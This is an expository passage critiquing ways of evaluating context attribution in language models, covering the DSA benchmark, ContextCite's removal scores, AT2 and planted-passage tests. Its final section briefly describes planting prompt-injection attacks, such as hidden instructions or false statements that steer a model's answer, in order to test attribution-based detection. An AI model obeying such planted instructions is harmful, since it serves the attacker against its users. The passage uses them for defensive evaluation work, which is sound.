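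The fixed order can also lower a method's score. In a model that writes text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so combining attention over several layers tends to move credit towards the beginning. If every token attended equally to itself and everything before it, two layers would put 84% of the credit on the first segment. Connections that bypass attention weaken this effect in real models, but it may be one reason attention rollout came last on all four. HETA's $M_i$ builds on the same calculation, so the order may have lowered HETA's score as well.

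Each text also comes with only one question, whereas SeqPG explains both labels of every joined text. A method can therefore do well by always favouring scientific vocabulary. The SciQ passage always contains the correct answer, so a program that searched the text for the word "leaves" and gave it all the credit would get a perfect score of 1.00 without running the model. The search would fail only if the same word appeared in the story, for example because the woman leaves the village. Putting the answer word in both segments would make the test harder.

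Because DSA has only one question per text, it also can't detect whether an attribution depends on the answer. Most of HETA's computation doesn't depend on it. The attention that reaches the answer's position is the same whichever token the model writes there, and the masking term compares the probabilities of all tokens at once. Only the curvature term would change if one asked why the model might have written "roots" instead of "leaves". This may do little harm when the model is confident, because masking the evidence then mainly lowers the probability of the token it wrote. But it makes HETA partly class-agnostic, a weakness it shares with attention weights.

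NarrativeQA has its own questions, which would allow a better version of the test. An experimenter could ask one question about the story and one about the science passage, and present the segments in both orders. An attribution that ignored the question could then average at most 0.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution means looking for sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution means looking for sources that caused the model to write it. DSA uses corroborative labels to grade methods that aim at contributive attribution.

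In the photosynthesis example, a model with 70 billion parameters surely learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves. If deleting the passage lowered the probability of "leaves" only from 0.97 to 0.95, the passage would support the answer but contribute very little to it.

When a model barely uses its context, ContextCite can show this by giving no part of the context a high score. DSA can't, because it scales the credit to add up to one. Suppose a faithful method gives the evidence and the story 0.01 each. After scaling, each has half of the credit and the DSA is zero, although the original scores correctly reflected that the model barely used either segment.

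A passage can also cause an answer it doesn't support. If the model misread the passage and answered "chloroplasts", that word in the passage would be the cause, but the annotators had no reason to mark it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give misreading as the main reason to prefer contributive attribution, because a search for supporting sources would find nothing, while a search for causes would lead to the sentence the model misread. Pramanik and colleagues describe no filter for wrong answers, so some of their attributions may explain a wrong answer while the marked tokens support the right one.

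The passages that support an answer can also differ from the ones the model relied on when several passages repeat a fact. If two passages state that photosynthesis happens in leaves, both support the answer, but the model may have relied on only one.

One could remove many of these cases by first asking the model each question without the passage and discarding the inputs it still answers correctly. In 2019, Sydorova and colleagues similarly discarded fake facts that were enough on their own to produce the answer.

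Pramanik and colleagues report a more direct test of cause on other collections. They took a method's five highest-scoring tokens, replaced what those tokens contribute inside the network with values from another run, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking of tokens correlated with the measured effects at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for gradients. This is better evidence for HETA than the DSA scores, but the test leaves out ReAgent and the other strong competitors. The effects were also small. Replacing the contributions of HETA's top five tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.143, a fall of about 13% in the probability.

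### Scoring by removal

If attribution is about causes, one can test it by removing sources and seeing how the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with whole sentences. Removing a sentence still leaves fairly normal text, so the objection that deletion produces broken input is weaker here than for single words.

Their first measure is the top-$k$ drop. For an answer $R$ to a question $Q$ about a context $C$, it is

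$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

where $C_{-k}$ is the context without the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. If removing a method's top sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.30, the drop is 1.10. If another method's top sentence lowers it only to 0.85, the drop is 0.06, and the first method has found the more important sentence.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores instead of only the highest. The experimenter repeatedly removes a random set of sentences and adds up the scores of those that remain to predict how probable the answer still is. The measure is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. Suppose sentence A has a score of 2 and sentence B a score of 0.5. The sums are 2.5 with both sentences, 2 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0 with neither. If the probabilities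 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, they are in the same order as the sums, so the correlation is 1.

ContextCite also computes its scores from random removals, by applying LIME's procedure to whole sentences. It fits the linear model to the logit of the answer's probability, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The penalty lets it use fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 runs for 98 sentences and found two that mattered, with weights of 58.1 and 33.9, while the next largest weight was 3.1.

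The assumption that few sentences matter seems reasonable for answering questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two. In 95% of the cases they examined, an answer had at most 6 relevant sentences, even though some contexts had hundreds. For summaries of news articles, the corresponding maximum was 11.

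Random subsets also reveal repeated evidence, which occlusion can miss. If two sentences each give the answer, some subsets leave out both. When each sentence is present half the time and either is enough, the linear fit gives each half of the full effect.

A removal test doesn't need anyone to mark evidence, and it works for wrong answers as well as right ones. But it favors ContextCite, which is trained to predict the effects of removing sentences, the same effects that both measures use for scoring. Ju and colleagues found with classifiers that each method tends to do best on the test most like its own calculation, so a high score here is less impressive for ContextCite than it would be for a gradient method. If the model can answer from its training, the drop is small for every method, and the test hardly distinguishes between them.

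Running the model dozens of times for each answer is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, propose a cheaper method called AT2. A transformer has many attention heads, separate units that each compute their own attention weights. AT2 learns one coefficient per head from removal experiments on a set of training examples, then scores a source $s$ in a new text as

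$$w_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient. The model computes the attention anyway, so a new attribution needs no extra runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 does about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every text, and much better than a plain average over heads for some models.

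One of their examples also shows why marking the evidence for an answer is difficult. The question asks for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game, and the model answers 21 yards. One attention head focused on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals in the passage. Only "21" states the answer, but a reader needs all three numbers to know that it is the shortest. An annotator looking for a minimal span might mark just "21", and credit on the other two would then add nothing to the DSA score.

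AT2 can also attribute an answer to the reasoning that a model writes before answering. If the model first writes "the passage mentions leaves" and then answers "leaves", most of the credit for the answer may fall on the model's own sentence instead of the passage. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reasoning tokens absorbing credit that should reach the original input. Tracing the credit back to the input requires attributing the reasoning too. If 80% of the credit for the answer is on a sentence of reasoning, and 90% of the credit for that sentence is on the science passage, 72% of the answer's credit reaches the passage by that route. DSA would not detect the problem, because it doesn't count credit outside the two segments.

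### Recovering a planted passage

The other way to establish a cause is to change the model's answer by adding a passage to a long context. The experimenter then checks whether the attribution method finds that passage. Yanting Wang and co-workers tested TracLLM, their attribution method for long contexts, this way in 2025. The planted passages were attacks, such as hidden instructions or false statements that lead the model to an answer the attacker chose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use ContextCite to detect such attacks.

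Let $P$ be the set of planted passages and $T_K$ the $K$ passages with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T_K \cap P|}{K}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_K \cap P|}{|P|}$$

Precision is the share of the returned passages that the experimenter planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that the method returned. Both depend on $K$, the number of passages the method returns. If the experimenter plants three passages and the method returns five, precision can't exceed 0.60 even if recall is perfect.

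Planting an answer in the input text works like planting a cue in a classifier's training data, but it requires no retraining, so the test applies to the model that people actually use. It also avoids answers from memory if the experimenter keeps only the inputs where the model gives the planted answer and confirms that it doesn't give that answer without the planted text.

Recall can still be misleading when there are several planted passages. If the model took the false answer from one of three identical statements, a method that found only that one would identify the cause correctly but have a recall of 0.33. Attacks are also unusually easy to find. An instruction to ignore the rest of the context stands out among encyclopedia articles, and a program that looked for commands might find it without running the model. High precision on such texts is weak evidence that a method could find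 the one ordinary sentence that changed an answer.

A subtler version would change a single fact in the input. For example, one could rewrite the science passage to say that photosynthesis happens mainly in the roots, leave everything else alone, and keep the input only if the model's answer changes from "leaves" to "roots". The word "roots" in the passage would then both support the answer and be a demonstrated cause of it, so DSA could use it as the evidence token without relying on an annotator's guess about which words the model used.
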